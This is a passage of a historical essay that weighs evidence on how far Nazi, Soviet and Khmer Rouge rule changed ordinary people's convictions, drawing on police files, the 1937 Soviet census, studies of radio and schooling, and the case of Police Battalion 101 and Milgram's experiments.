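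The police themselves often doubted what informers told them. In the wartime Ruhr, according to *"Polenfreundlichkeit" and Pettiness* (2024), they frequently put accusations of "friendliness to Poland" down to personal vendettas. Robert Gellately (1997), in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*, the historian who did most to bring these files to wider attention, says the findings should make historians rethink what "willingness, consent, and support" mean in a dictatorship. The evidence is also patchy. The regime burned most of the Gestapo's files or lost them in the bombing, and Gellately (2015), in *The Gestapo*, a book review, notes that about 70,000 survived in Düsseldorf and 19,000 in Würzburg only by chance. (Radio propaganda seems to have encouraged denunciations too, at least in some districts.)

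### The Soviet census of 1937

On 6 January 1937, Orthodox Christmas Eve, more than a million census officials asked Soviet citizens aged 16 and over about their religion. Stalin had edited the form himself, and historians believe the question was his idea. Under the instructions, people were to answer according to their current beliefs, not their family's former church. That morning *Pravda*, the party newspaper, told its readers to expect very few believers.

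In the 1937 Soviet census, after almost twenty years of government campaigns against religion, most adults still declared themselves believers. *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses* (Corley, 1994) reports about 55.3 million believers and 42.2 million non-believers, with fewer than 900,000 people not answering. Believers made up 56.2 percent of all adults, or 56.7 percent of those who answered.

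An official wrote down each person's answer in front of them, so the answers were not anonymous. There were rumours that the government would tax believers, deport them or treat them as it had treated the kulaks, and some people ran away from home to avoid the question. Anyone who said "believer" in these conditions probably meant it. Other rumours said that if enough people called themselves Orthodox, the League of Nations would ask why the government had closed the churches, and the government would have to reopen them. These may have persuaded a few doubters to say they believed. At a wood factory near Arkhangelsk, 24 workers switched from "nonbeliever" to "believer" because somebody had told them the question was about belief in Soviet power. They switched back once the official had explained the question. Corley still thinks the figures are broadly accurate, and since telling the truth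 was riskier for believers than for atheists, the true number of believers may have been higher.

In the census, 35 percent of people aged 16 to 19 said they were religious believers, compared with 78 percent of people in their fifties and 93 percent of those over seventy. Soviet schools and youth groups could have caused this gap, but young people also had careers to protect by hiding their faith, and in many countries the young are less religious than their grandparents. One census cannot show how much of the gap was due to the party.

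The government never published the results. It dismissed the head of the census in May and annulled the count on 25 September. The next day *Pravda* carried a statement, quoted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Lost Census*, blaming "crude violations of the principles of statistical science". The state arrested and executed the organisers. The historian Catherine Merridale thinks the main reason for the suppression was that the population figures exposed the deaths from the famine, while Corley considers the answers on religion equally important.

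A new census in 1939 left religion out, but some believers refused to take part. One couple in Mordovia, a region south-east of Moscow, told the official that they needed a priest and a church, not a census. When a court there imposed three months in prison or fines of 300 roubles on some of those who refused, officials reported that peasants in the courtroom applauded and shouted "Too little". This may not reflect what the peasants believed, because they had every reason to show enthusiasm and the officials had every reason to report it.

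Religious belief is only indirect evidence about morality, since a believer could still think that the kulaks had deserved what they got. But the Soviet census taken in the first week of 1937 shows that most adults were still religious after their government had spent two decades trying to eliminate religion, and that tens of millions were willing to admit it to an official.

### Refugees and diarists

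In 1950 and 1951, Harvard researchers questioned Soviet refugees, most of whom had left during the war and were living in West Germany, Austria or the United States. The researchers held several hundred long interviews and collected more than 2,000 written questionnaires, promising to keep names confidential. The sociologist Alex Inkeles and the psychologist Raymond Bauer published the main findings in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959).

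The Soviet refugees hated the secret police and the collective farms, as one would expect from people who had chosen not to go home and were talking to Americans during the Cold War. Their praise for parts of the system is more informative because it is more surprising. Large majorities wanted to keep free schooling and state medical care, and most also thought the state should own heavy industry. Younger refugees tended to accept more of the system than older ones. The refugees had adopted some of the regime's ideas about what a government should provide without accepting its treatment of its supposed enemies. But they were not a cross-section of the country, and the most committed communists were presumably still in the Soviet Union.

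In *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), a study of the new steel city of Magnitogorsk, the historian Stephen Kotkin suggested that asking who believed was partly the wrong question. Workers learned to "speak Bolshevik", describing themselves in official terms, as shock workers or as proletarians who had overcome their backwardness, because they needed this language to get a job, a room or a promotion. They did not have to believe it, but they had to take part as if they believed. Kotkin did not think they were all lying. Many were proud of the city they were building, and the same person could both believe and disbelieve.

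Jochen Hellbeck, a German historian, thought this made Soviet people sound too calculating, as if each had a fully formed private self and used the official language when it was useful. In *Revolution on My Mind* (2006) and earlier work, he examined diaries from the 1930s whose writers used that language when they were alone and tried to become the kind of people it described.

The best known of them is Stepan Podlubny, the son of a Ukrainian peasant whom the authorities had deported as a kulak. Podlubny went to Moscow with his mother, used false papers to hide his origins and found work at the *Pravda* printing plant. He filled his diary with worries about his weak will and the kulak he feared was still inside him. In 1933, when he heard that people were starving in Ukraine, he wrote that those who died were weak-willed and that the peasants who were left would be easier to re-educate.

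Podlubny probably did not write his diary for the police to find, because in it he admitted to being a kulak's son, which would have ruined him. His remark about the famine is therefore much better evidence of a changed conviction than anything he could have said at a meeting. He later lost faith in the regime, after the police arrested his mother in 1937. Hellbeck's diarists show that sincere conversion happened, but they tended to be literate, self-absorbed and eager to get on in the new society. Kotkin's account may better fit a tired steelworker with three children.

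Denunciation is harder to interpret in the Soviet Union than in Germany. Soviet law made it a crime not to report counter-revolutionary acts, so someone who informed on a colleague may only have been protecting himself. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick read many letters of denunciation in the archives. Some writers were convinced communists exposing supposed enemies, some were tenants who wanted a neighbour's room in a shared flat, and others were collective farmers complaining about chairmen who robbed or beat them. These farmers had no independent court or newspaper to turn to, so informing was one of the few ways they could get help. Despite the cult of Pavlik Morozov, a boy celebrated for denouncing his father, Fitzpatrick came across few people who had denounced their own relatives.

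### Muttering in Cambodia

The evidence for Cambodia is much thinner. It has no known counterpart to the SD's reports or the census of 1937, and the regime lasted less than four years. Townspeople, who were the most likely to keep diaries, had good reason to hide that they could write. The cadres' notebooks record what their owners said in front of colleagues, and prison confessions record what guards wanted to hear. This leaves the memories of survivors, who told their stories after the regime had fallen and had no reason to admit they had ever believed in it.

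Some survivors of the Khmer Rouge remember private mockery. Radha Manickam, a young Christian whom the regime drove out of Phnom Penh in 1975, told his story to his biographer, Les Sillars, who retells part of it in *We and Pol Pot*, in The American Conservative. According to one song on the loudspeakers, people's hearts were warm in winter because they were free of capitalism. When Manickam stepped into a cold rice paddy in the morning, he would grumble that his heart was not warm. Farmers who had once supported the revolution muttered their own versions of its slogans. In one, they used to farm with the help of the heavens and eat rice, and now they farmed with dams and canals and ate gruel.

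One evening in December 1976, Manickam was threshing rice when the young soldier in charge began to sing new words to the tune playing on the loudspeakers. He sang that living under Angkar was painful and that they were starving. Manickam silently agreed and went on turning the stalks. After a couple of verses, child spies came up behind the soldier, beat him with a bamboo pole and their fists, and dragged him off. Manickam heard the next day that he was dead.

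This closely resembles the villagers' meeting. The soldier objected first, the children removed him, and at least one person who agreed with him kept quiet. Manickam's story also shows that not everyone who carried arms for the regime believed in it. But the jokes and the song were about hunger, and the farmers who made up the parodies may have resented the bad food without objecting to the murder of townspeople.

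### What the evidence supports

In Germany, both conduct and public norms changed. Denunciation files show ordinary people confidently using the new rules, even for purposes unrelated to Nazism. Opinion reports suggest that many Germans privately accepted the exclusion of Jews, but do not show that most approved of murder. The reports also cannot show whether indifference to Jews was new, because there are no secret reports from the 1920s for comparison. Such indifference mattered far more in 1941 than in 1928, but many Bavarian farmers may have been just as indifferent in 1928.

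Soviet citizens also changed what they did and what they would say aloud about "enemies", but the census makes it very unlikely that the party had replaced the convictions of the adult population as a whole. Genuine conversion was probably most common among young, educated people who hoped to advance, such as Podlubny and Lev Kopelev. Even the regime's opponents could adopt its ideas about schools and hospitals, though these had nothing to do with killing.

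In Cambodia, conduct changed enormously, mostly under force. Public norms changed too, in that everyone knew what they must not say, but armed men and their child spies did much of the enforcement that neighbours and colleagues did in Germany. There is no good evidence that most Cambodians' private convictions changed. Some converts may be missing from survivors' accounts, though, because the young soldiers and children who were most likely to have converted also had the most reason to keep quiet about it after 1979.

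## How much did radio and schooling do?

Economists have tried to separate the effect of propaganda on Germans from the effects of fear, self-interest and everything else that changed after 1933, which cannot be done with police files and opinion reports. They compare towns that had better radio reception with towns that had worse, and Germans who were children under the Nazis with those born earlier or later. If these groups voted, acted or answered questions differently, propaganda may be the reason.

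### The same transmitters with different news

German stations began broadcasting in 1923, under state supervision, and by the start of 1933 about a quarter of households had a licensed radio. In the Weimar Republic's last years, the government broadcast political news that favoured it and largely kept Nazi speakers off the air. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government took control of the stations. For the next five weeks they broadcast his campaign for the election of 5 March.

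Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this switch to estimate how much radio changed the vote. They relied on signal strength, which depends on the transmitter's power and distance and the hills in between, rather than comparing people who owned radios with people who did not. Radio owners were probably richer and more urban, and might have voted differently anyway.

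Suppose two similar towns are forty kilometres from the same transmitter, one on open ground and the other behind a ridge. While the radio carries pro-government news, the Nazi vote grows more slowly in the town with good reception. Radio may be the reason, or that town may have more factories or a better railway. In March 1933, only the broadcasts have changed. If the town with good reception now swings more strongly towards the Nazis than the other, its economy cannot easily explain both results.

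Adena and colleagues estimate that radio lowered the Nazi share of the vote by about four percentage points in 1930, when the party's opponents controlled broadcasting, and raised it by about three in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control. They estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent instead of 18.2 percent in 1930, and 41.0 percent instead of 43.9 percent in 1933.

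Three points is a large effect for five weeks of radio, but even without it the party would have won 41 percent in March, nearly eight points more than its 33.1 percent in November 1932. The Nazis' nationalist allies won another 8 percent in March, which gave the coalition a narrow majority. Without radio the coalition might have fallen just short, but that would hardly have stopped a government that was already locking up Communist deputies.

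The method is less reliable for February 1933, because the broadcasts were not the only thing that changed that month. Storm troopers were breaking up opposition meetings, and the government was closing newspapers. If they did this more in places with good reception, which tended to be near large cities, some of the effect credited to radio was due to intimidation. The estimates also describe a hypothetical Germany without radio, where parties might have held more rallies or printed more leaflets.

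### Persuasion or encouragement?

Radio also helped the Nazis recruit members as they consolidated their rule. Later it encouraged ordinary Germans to act against Jews. In areas with better reception, the authorities deported more Jews after denunciations, and more readers wrote to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic weekly that published letters exposing Jews and their friends.

Broadcasts could have had these effects without changing anyone's mind. A man who already hated his Jewish neighbour might hear a speech, realise that the police would be on his side, and send the letter denouncing him that he had long wanted to write. Economists call this coordination, meaning that people act together more easily when each knows what the others have heard. (The same word is used for the Nazi takeover of clubs and professions.) Granovetter's model would predict this if a broadcast convinced people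 with high thresholds that many others were ready to join in.

Adena and colleagues infer that radio also persuaded people. The election results support this, because people voting in private had less need to know what their neighbours would do (although many voters were frightened in March 1933). The results from places where antisemitism had historically been low also support it. Antisemitic propaganda backfired there, and better reception went with fewer hostile acts. If radio had only shown antisemites that others agreed with them, it should have made little difference where there were few antisemites. The lower number of hostile acts suggests that listeners judged what they heard and that some were repelled by it.

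This reasoning is good but not conclusive. In a town where most people disliked the campaign against Jews, a radio speech may have prompted them to say so to one another, which would also be a kind of coordination. The denunciations are even harder to interpret, because someone like the Düsseldorf lover who planted a leaflet could have learned from the radio what the police would act on without believing the rest of what he heard.

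### Medieval pogroms and elections before 1914

To find out whether older prejudice made propaganda more effective, researchers need a measure of prejudice from before the Nazis. There are no polls of German attitudes toward Jews from 1900, so researchers use records of what people in each town did.

The oldest records concern the Black Death of 1348–50, when townspeople in many places murdered the local Jews, often after accusing them of poisoning wells. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2012) summarise their research on more than 300 towns and cities. Places that had persecuted Jews during the plague were more likely to do so again between 1920 and 1945. Their inhabitants attacked more synagogues, sent more antisemitic letters and gave the Nazi party more votes.

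It is hard to know what connects events nearly six centuries apart. By the sixteenth century most larger cities no longer had a Jewish community, so if hatred of Jews survived in them, parents must have passed it on to children who had never met a Jew. A medieval pogrom may also be a sign of a more general trait in a town, such as hostility to outsiders.

Election results from just before the First World War are easier to interpret than the Nazi vote of 1932, when a Nazi voter might have wanted work or order. In 1881 some 265,000 people signed a petition asking Chancellor Bismarck to restrict Jewish immigration, keep Jews out of teaching and the army, and withdraw their equal rights. From the 1890s several parties campaigned on little besides hostility to Jews, so people who voted for them almost certainly did so for that reason. These parties never did well nationally, but in 1893 they won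 more than a tenth of the vote in a tenth of all districts, and over 40 percent in a few places.

These parties did not run candidates everywhere. Voigtländer and Voth count a town with no candidate as having no antisemitic voters in some of their calculations, although antisemites there may just have had no one to vote for. Leaving such towns out did not change their main results.

### Germans who were children under Hitler

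Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used the election results in a study of people who grew up under the regime. In 1996 and 2006, the German General Social Survey asked seven questions about Jews. They took the answers of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents, and ordered each scale from 1 (least antisemitic) to 7 (most antisemitic).

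| Subject of the question | Share answering 5, 6 or 7 | Used to define "committed" antisemites |
|---|---|---|
| Jews exploit their victim status | 45.7% | Yes |
| Jews have too much influence in the world | 27.2% | Yes |
| Unease about a Jew marrying into the family | 25.7% | No |
| Jews should not have equal rights | 21.5% | No |
| Jews are responsible for their own persecution | 17.0% | Yes |
| No shame about German crimes against Jews | 13.1% | No |
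| Unease about a Jewish neighbour | 11.8% | No |

Voigtländer and Voth call people committed antisemites if they scored at least 6 on all three questions marked "yes". About 4 percent of Germans did, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. After allowing for education, sex, town size and similar differences, people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6 percent. They also scored 0.35 points higher on the average of all seven questions, compared with 3.15 for everyone else.

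"Everyone else" includes people born as late as the 1970s, and antisemitism generally declined from one generation to the next, so it is fairer to compare the people born in the 1930s with others born before 1950. This reduces the excess to 3.9 points and the difference in average scores to 0.20. These differences are still clear more than fifty years after the regime fell, but the 5.8-point figure probably overstates the effect of a Nazi childhood.

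Where people lived mattered at least as much as when they were born. Slightly more than 2 percent of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of towns where antisemitic parties had the least support between 1890 and 1912, compared with nearly 8 percent in the third where those parties had the most. (The chart's caption gives a slightly looser definition, scores of at least 5.) The comparison includes respondents of all ages, many of whom never attended school under the Nazis, so it measures how long local prejudice lasted rather than the effect of schooling.

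Combining the two comparisons shows the effect of indoctrination. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that in a town where antisemitic parties had won no votes, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points. Each additional 10 points in those parties' average vote share added about 4 more. In their earlier paper, they found a much weaker effect among people who grew up in areas with substantial support for left-wing parties.

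In a press report in the Macau Daily Times, Voth said that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe". Alfons Heck, who as a boy watched the Gestapo take away his friend Heinz, gave a similar explanation from experience, writing that children of his age never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their own opposition, and that few were. Inherited prejudice seems to have made the new propaganda more effective, so historians need not choose between the two sides of the old dispute about whether Nazi antisemitism was inherited or new.

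Radio propaganda backfired in places with little tradition of antisemitism, but growing up under the Nazis still made people there more antisemitic, though less so than elsewhere. The results may differ because the radio research measured hostile acts in the 1930s, while the research on childhood measured opinions in old age. Another possible reason is that an adult in 1935 could compare a broadcast with his memories of, say, a Jewish doctor, while a seven-year-old had far fewer such memories.

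### Was it the schools?

The Nazis changed schooling throughout Germany at once, so Voigtländer and Voth had no German children with ordinary schooling to use for comparison. They reasoned by elimination. Radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head varied from town to town, but none of these predicted how much more antisemitic the exposed generation became. Schools and the Hitler Youth were the same everywhere, and Voigtländer and Voth concluded that these probably caused most of the increase.

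This is compatible with the findings on radio, since propaganda may have prompted adults to denounce Jews in 1938 without affecting what the children of that time believed sixty years later. But many other things were also the same, or nearly so, for all German children born in the 1930s. They lived through the war, and many lost their fathers, their homes or both. They then heard their parents complain about the occupation, and as adults they lived through long arguments about compensation for Jewish victims. Almost half of all respondents thought that Jews exploited their victim status, an opinion they could not have learned at school under the Nazis.

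The children's ages raise a further doubt. People born in 1939 were at most six when the regime collapsed and had barely started school. Even the junior branch of the Hitler Youth took children only from age ten, so nearly half of those born in the 1930s never joined. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children form preferences for their own group before they start school, and they quote Heck's memory of swallowing nationalist instruction at five or six "as naturally as our morning milk". This answer is reasonable, but it implies that nurseries, picture books and parents mattered as much as the curriculum.

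If schooling was responsible, its effects should be strongest among people born in the 1920s, who had the most Nazi schooling. Their average views were more antisemitic than those of other generations, and the women, though not the men, included more committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, and died there. In support, they found that in towns with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of this generation had survived to be surveyed. The explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence lacks the opinions of the men who received the most indoctrination and could have acted on it as soldiers.

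*Learning to Participate in Politics* (2017) points to another possible cause, the expulsion of Jewish professionals. The Nazis expelled them everywhere, but some regions lost more than others. The study compares age groups across these regions and finds that the expulsions did lasting damage to the political attitudes of Germans who were young at the time. Some of the apparent effect of Nazi lessons may therefore come from losing good teachers and doctors, or from seeing respected people driven out.

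Preference falsification can also distort survey answers. Germans born after the war learned at school that antisemitic remarks were unacceptable, and some may have hidden opinions that their parents would have admitted to an interviewer. If so, part of the gap between generations was a difference in candour. On the other hand, people born in the 1930s had spent fifty years in a society that condemned Nazism, and many must have changed their minds, so the effect in 1945 may have been much larger than what remained by the time of the survey.

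Benjamin Ortmeyer, who headed a research centre on Nazi education in Frankfurt and had no part in the study, told the press that its conclusions were "absolutely plausible". They are, but by the strictest measure only about one in ten Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites when surveyed. The higher average scores show that the generation's opinions shifted beyond a few fanatics, though they were not completely replaced.

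The schooling of those born in the 1930s also cannot explain the killing, because the oldest of them were eleven when the mass shootings of Jews began in 1941. The policemen and officials who carried out the Holocaust had mostly left school before the Nazis took control of education.

### Textbooks in China and in democratic Germany

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, mention Nazi Germany as a striking case in which schooling and beliefs changed together, but say it is difficult in such cases to tell whether the schooling was the cause. They found a better test in China, where the government introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, openly intending to shape pupils' beliefs. Provinces adopted the books in different years. In each province, pupils who started the year before the change used only the old books, and those who started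 a year later used only the new ones.

The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who came from 29 provinces. Suppose one province changed its books in 2007 and another did not. The researchers could compare the first province's 2006 starters with its 2007 starters, then subtract the difference between the same two years in the second province. This removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of changes that affected the whole country, such as an economic boom. Provinces did not adopt the books in random order, since they waited until they had trained their teachers. But it is hard to see why that would affect one year's pupils and not those a year older.

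Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They also considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets and unrestricted democracy. Most of these changes were in the direction the government wanted, although the students could read other views on the internet and knew that the party had political reasons for what it taught.

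The government did not always succeed. It wanted pupils to care more about the environment, but their views moved the other way. It also wanted them to think of the Chinese nation as including many ethnic groups, but the change in their views was too small to distinguish from chance. Behaviour changed less than opinion. Students who had used the new books invested less in stocks and bonds, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have cooperated with members of ethnic minorities.

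This is much stronger evidence than the German survey that a curriculum alone can change what people say they believe. But students at a leading university are unusual, and they had good reason to sound loyal to a government that was still in power, although the researchers worded the questions to be unlike an exam and saw no sign that the students were reciting correct answers. The textbooks taught trust in the government and caution about markets. Nobody asked the students to accept that some of their classmates had no rights, and the effect was weak on views about relations between ethnic groups, the subject closest to the moral circle.

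Schools can also reduce support for a dictatorship's ideas. In *Learning from the Past*, Braghieri and Eichmeyer (2024) studied a large German state where the senior history course alternated between Nazi Germany and communist East Germany from one year group to the next. They surveyed more than 2,000 former pupils about twelve years after graduation. Those who had studied East Germany still knew somewhat more about it and were less inclined to support the extreme left. This makes it more plausible that lessons can affect opinions for a long time, although twelve years is much less than fifty and these pupils could hear every side of the argument. Independent replications of the two studies of Nazi propaganda are still hard to find, and would be more useful than further studies of mild textbooks.

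### The Soviet Union and Cambodia

Researchers would struggle to repeat the radio study for Stalin's Soviet Union. The method requires competitive elections before and after the government changed the broadcasts, and Russia's last such election was in November 1917. Many Soviet listeners also heard the radio through loudspeakers wired to a local station, so hills and distance are a weaker guide to who could hear it. The gap in religious belief between young and old in the 1937 census is too ambiguous to measure the effect of Soviet schooling.

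The regions that the Soviet Union annexed in 1939 and 1940, such as western Ukraine, might offer a better comparison. Soviet schooling began there about twenty years later than across the old border. But children in these regions had also grown up under other governments, often with a different church, and had escaped the famine of 1932–33. Any difference between their later opinions and those of people across the border could therefore have several causes.

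Cambodians who were eight or ten when they lived in the Khmer Rouge's work groups and spy units are now around sixty, so researchers could still survey them about their views on obedience, revenge or duty to parents. The results would be difficult to interpret because almost every child in the country was treated similarly and a great many died. The survivors had also been through civil war, hunger and the loss of relatives, any of which could change a person's morals even without Angkar's teaching.

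## Why did ordinary people take part in killing?

Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that shot Jews in occupied Poland, is unusually well documented because prosecutors in Hamburg later questioned 210 of its former members. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses their statements to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre.

The men were 39 years old on average. More than 60 percent were working class, mainly dockers, lorry drivers, warehousemen and the like, and most of the others were salesmen or clerks. They had become policemen because the army thought them too old for the front, and nobody had selected them for killing. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi party, and most of those had joined in 1937 or later. Most of the men came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, and many had probably supported the left.

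### Józefów, 13 July 1942

The commander was Major Wilhelm Trapp, a career policeman of 53 whose men called him "Papa Trapp". He had orders to round up about 1,800 Jews in the village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. The day before, a reserve lieutenant who owned a timber business had said he could not take part in shooting women and children. His superiors let him escort the labourers instead.

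Trapp spoke to the battalion at daybreak with tears in his eyes. He said he disliked the orders but they came from above, and he reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped forward too.

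This seems to fit Granovetter's threshold model, since several men were ready to leave once they had seen somebody do it safely. It is less clear why only about a dozen left. The others may have needed to see more people go first, or they may have had no objection. They also had only moments to decide, and none of them had yet seen what the work was like.

More men dropped out during the day. The policemen paired off with their victims, walked them into the forest, made them lie face down and shot them in the neck at a sergeant's signal. One man shot an old woman and could not continue. Another asked to stop when he learned that his second victim, a woman with her daughter, was a German Jew from Kassel. Several stayed near the trucks and pretended to be busy. Browning later estimated, very roughly, that 10 to 20 percent of the reservists refused or avoided shooting. Most of the men assigned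 to the firing squads kept shooting until evening, by which time about 1,500 people were dead.

### What refusal cost

The men who refused at Józefów received extra guard duty and unpleasant jobs, and some lost their chance of promotion. One recalled that the officers considered him "no man" and therefore left him out of later shootings. But a vengeful officer put another man on a firing squad because he had not yet shot anyone. The lieutenant with the timber business told Trapp that he would not join any more actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to. Trapp protected him, and that November the lieutenant went home to a better post.

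Refusal was usually survivable elsewhere too. Kitterman's *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988) documented 85 cases in which Germans refused to kill civilians or prisoners of war, and found no proof that any of them died for it. In 49 cases, refusing had no bad consequences. Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant who would not shoot 780 Soviet prisoners, received the harshest punishment. He spent the last years of the war in Buchenwald concentration camp, though he kept his rank and pay. The SS court objected mainly that he had taught his men that the law allowed them to refuse. Kitterman's count later rose to 135 cases, still without a death, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

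According to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS*, defence lawyers at the post-war trials could not name one man whom the regime had executed or sent to a camp for disobeying an order to kill Jews. The lawyers had strong reason to look for such a case, and the comrades of any man shot for refusing could have testified about it.

Kitterman notes that soldiers and policemen generally believed disobedience would endanger their lives. Officers, who knew more law and had superiors to appeal to, account for 57 of his 85 cases of refusal. Fear of execution may therefore explain some obedience even where the danger was imaginary. It does not explain Józefów well, because the commander there offered to excuse men from the killing and protected the first one who accepted.

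### Browning against Goldhagen

Most of the former policemen told the prosecutors that they had no choice or had not heard Trapp's offer. A few were more candid. One said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward, and another said, "I was cowardly." Two who had refused to take part explained that they had businesses at home and did not need a police career. Browning concluded from such answers that conformity and ambition had mattered a great deal.

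Browning also thought that killing became easier with practice. After Józefów, the battalion mostly surrounded ghettos while auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war drove people onto the trains. The policemen remembered this with little sense of responsibility because they had "only" stood in the cordon. They also searched the forests for Jews in hiding and shot them. They drank heavily. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators* attributes 38,000 shootings and 45,000 deportations to the battalion alone, whereas The Holocaust Chronicle gives the same totals for the battalion and other police units combined.

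Daniel Goldhagen read the same interrogations and reached a different conclusion. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) records their debate at the Holocaust Museum in Washington. Goldhagen claimed that an "eliminationist" antisemitism, which held that Germany had to get rid of the Jews and their influence, had been common sense in Germany since the nineteenth century. He argued that the killers shared this belief and so thought the killing was right. He noted that men of the battalion volunteered for firing squads and ordered copies of photographs of their operations. One member of a police battalion said he had believed that all Jews were criminals and subhumans, and that it had never occurred to him to evade the order.

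Goldhagen's best evidence comes from a death march that left the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. The guards went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 other women who had set out with them. Obedience cannot explain these killings, but they don't show whether the guards had brought their hatred from home or learned it in the camp.

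Browning replied with cases in which German antisemitism was absent or weaker. Fourteen young men from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed, served in Battalion 101. A German witness recalled that the Luxembourgers in his company were present at every action. Two of the Luxembourgers later published memoirs that listed their acts of defiance but never mentioned Jews. In January 1943 some of the battalion's policemen were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a colleague. They went to the nearest suspect village, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, burned the village down and returned to the cinema. The Luxembourg evidence depends on one witness and on what the two memoirs omit, but the second case shows that these policemen could kill helpless people who were not Jewish.

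In Mir, in Belorussia, a Jew named Oswald Rufeisen passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter for thirteen German policemen. Three of them never joined the expeditions against Jews, and nobody bothered them about it. Some of the others enjoyed the killing, but Rufeisen had the impression that most thought it unclean and preferred not to discuss it. His account is more persuasive than the policemen's own because he had no reason to excuse them.

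Goldhagen and Browning disagreed most sharply over how far to trust the killers' own testimony. Goldhagen threw out any statement that favoured the speaker unless other evidence supported it. Browning objected that this removed nearly all signs of reluctance in advance, leaving only willing killers. One policeman, for example, first denied almost everything, then came back two days later to say that at Józefów he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the woods and vomited. But Goldhagen's suspicion was reasonable, because the men were talking to prosecutors, and under German law racial hatred was one of the motives that could turn a killing into murder. Their near silence about antisemitism is therefore weak evidence that they felt none.

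Goldhagen also argued that peer pressure could not have made men who disapproved shoot, because a unit that disapproved would have pressed its members not to. This overlooks preference falsification, in which people hide their real views. Each man may have thought that he alone had doubts. Browning argued that many of the men were not thinking about the victims at all. One who stayed said that he had believed he could cope and that "without me the Jews were not going to escape their situation anyway". Nine years of treating Jews as outsiders may have made such indifference easier, even for people who did not hate them.

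Most historians have rejected Goldhagen's claim that a single cause is enough to explain the killing, but they agree with him and Browning that large numbers of ordinary Germans killed without being forced to. The New York Review of Books describes later research as mostly confirming and extending the earlier findings. Some of this research gives ideology more weight than Browning did in 1991. Edward Westermann's work on the police battalions, for instance, stresses the years of training and barracks culture that taught policemen to see themselves as soldiers in a racial war. Historians still disagree about how much weight ideology deserves.

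### What Milgram's experiments predict

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited volunteers for what he said was research on memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising it by 15 volts each time up to 450. The other man was working for Milgram, and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Milgram tried 23 versions, and the results varied greatly.

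| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard: cries from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the victim's hand on the plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter is called away | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Victim is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Somebody else gives the shock | 37 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

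*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock, and found that 43.6 percent of the volunteers gave it. The common summary that most people obey is true of only some versions. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. If he was right, obedience should be highest when the authority is close and consistent and the victim is far away.

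At Józefów, Major Trapp, the battalion's commander, wept, offered his men a way out and stayed away from the forest where they did the shooting. The victims were within arm's reach, and a dozen comrades had openly refused. Judging by Milgram's figures, far fewer men should have carried on. The captains and sergeants did stay and give orders, which may account for part of the difference. But the men seem to have cared more about the opinion of the comrades beside them than about Trapp's authority. Milgram's variant in which someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end, is a much better match for the battalion's later work, when others did most of the violence and the policemen stood in the cordon.

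Researchers using Milgram's archive have also found that his experimenters departed from the script and that some volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and her colleagues later reported that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop giving them. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, a 2021 study, the psychologist Emilie Caspar advises caution in drawing conclusions about genocide from laboratory experiments, including her own.

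### Followers, excuses and duties

*Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) argues that Milgram's volunteers showed "engaged followership", meaning that they were helping with a cause they believed in. They tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no other choice. On this account, people who identify with a leader and his purpose will go furthest and show the most initiative. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with an online task. In two studies, people who thought they were helping neuroscience continued longer than those who thought they were helping social science, but a third study did not reproduce the result.

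Engaged followership describes the Helmbrechts guards and the eager volunteers well. It is less convincing for men who were bitter about what they had done and would not talk about it afterwards. The theory could still account for them if they identified with their comrades rather than with the killing of Jews, but it would then be close to Browning's explanation, conformity.

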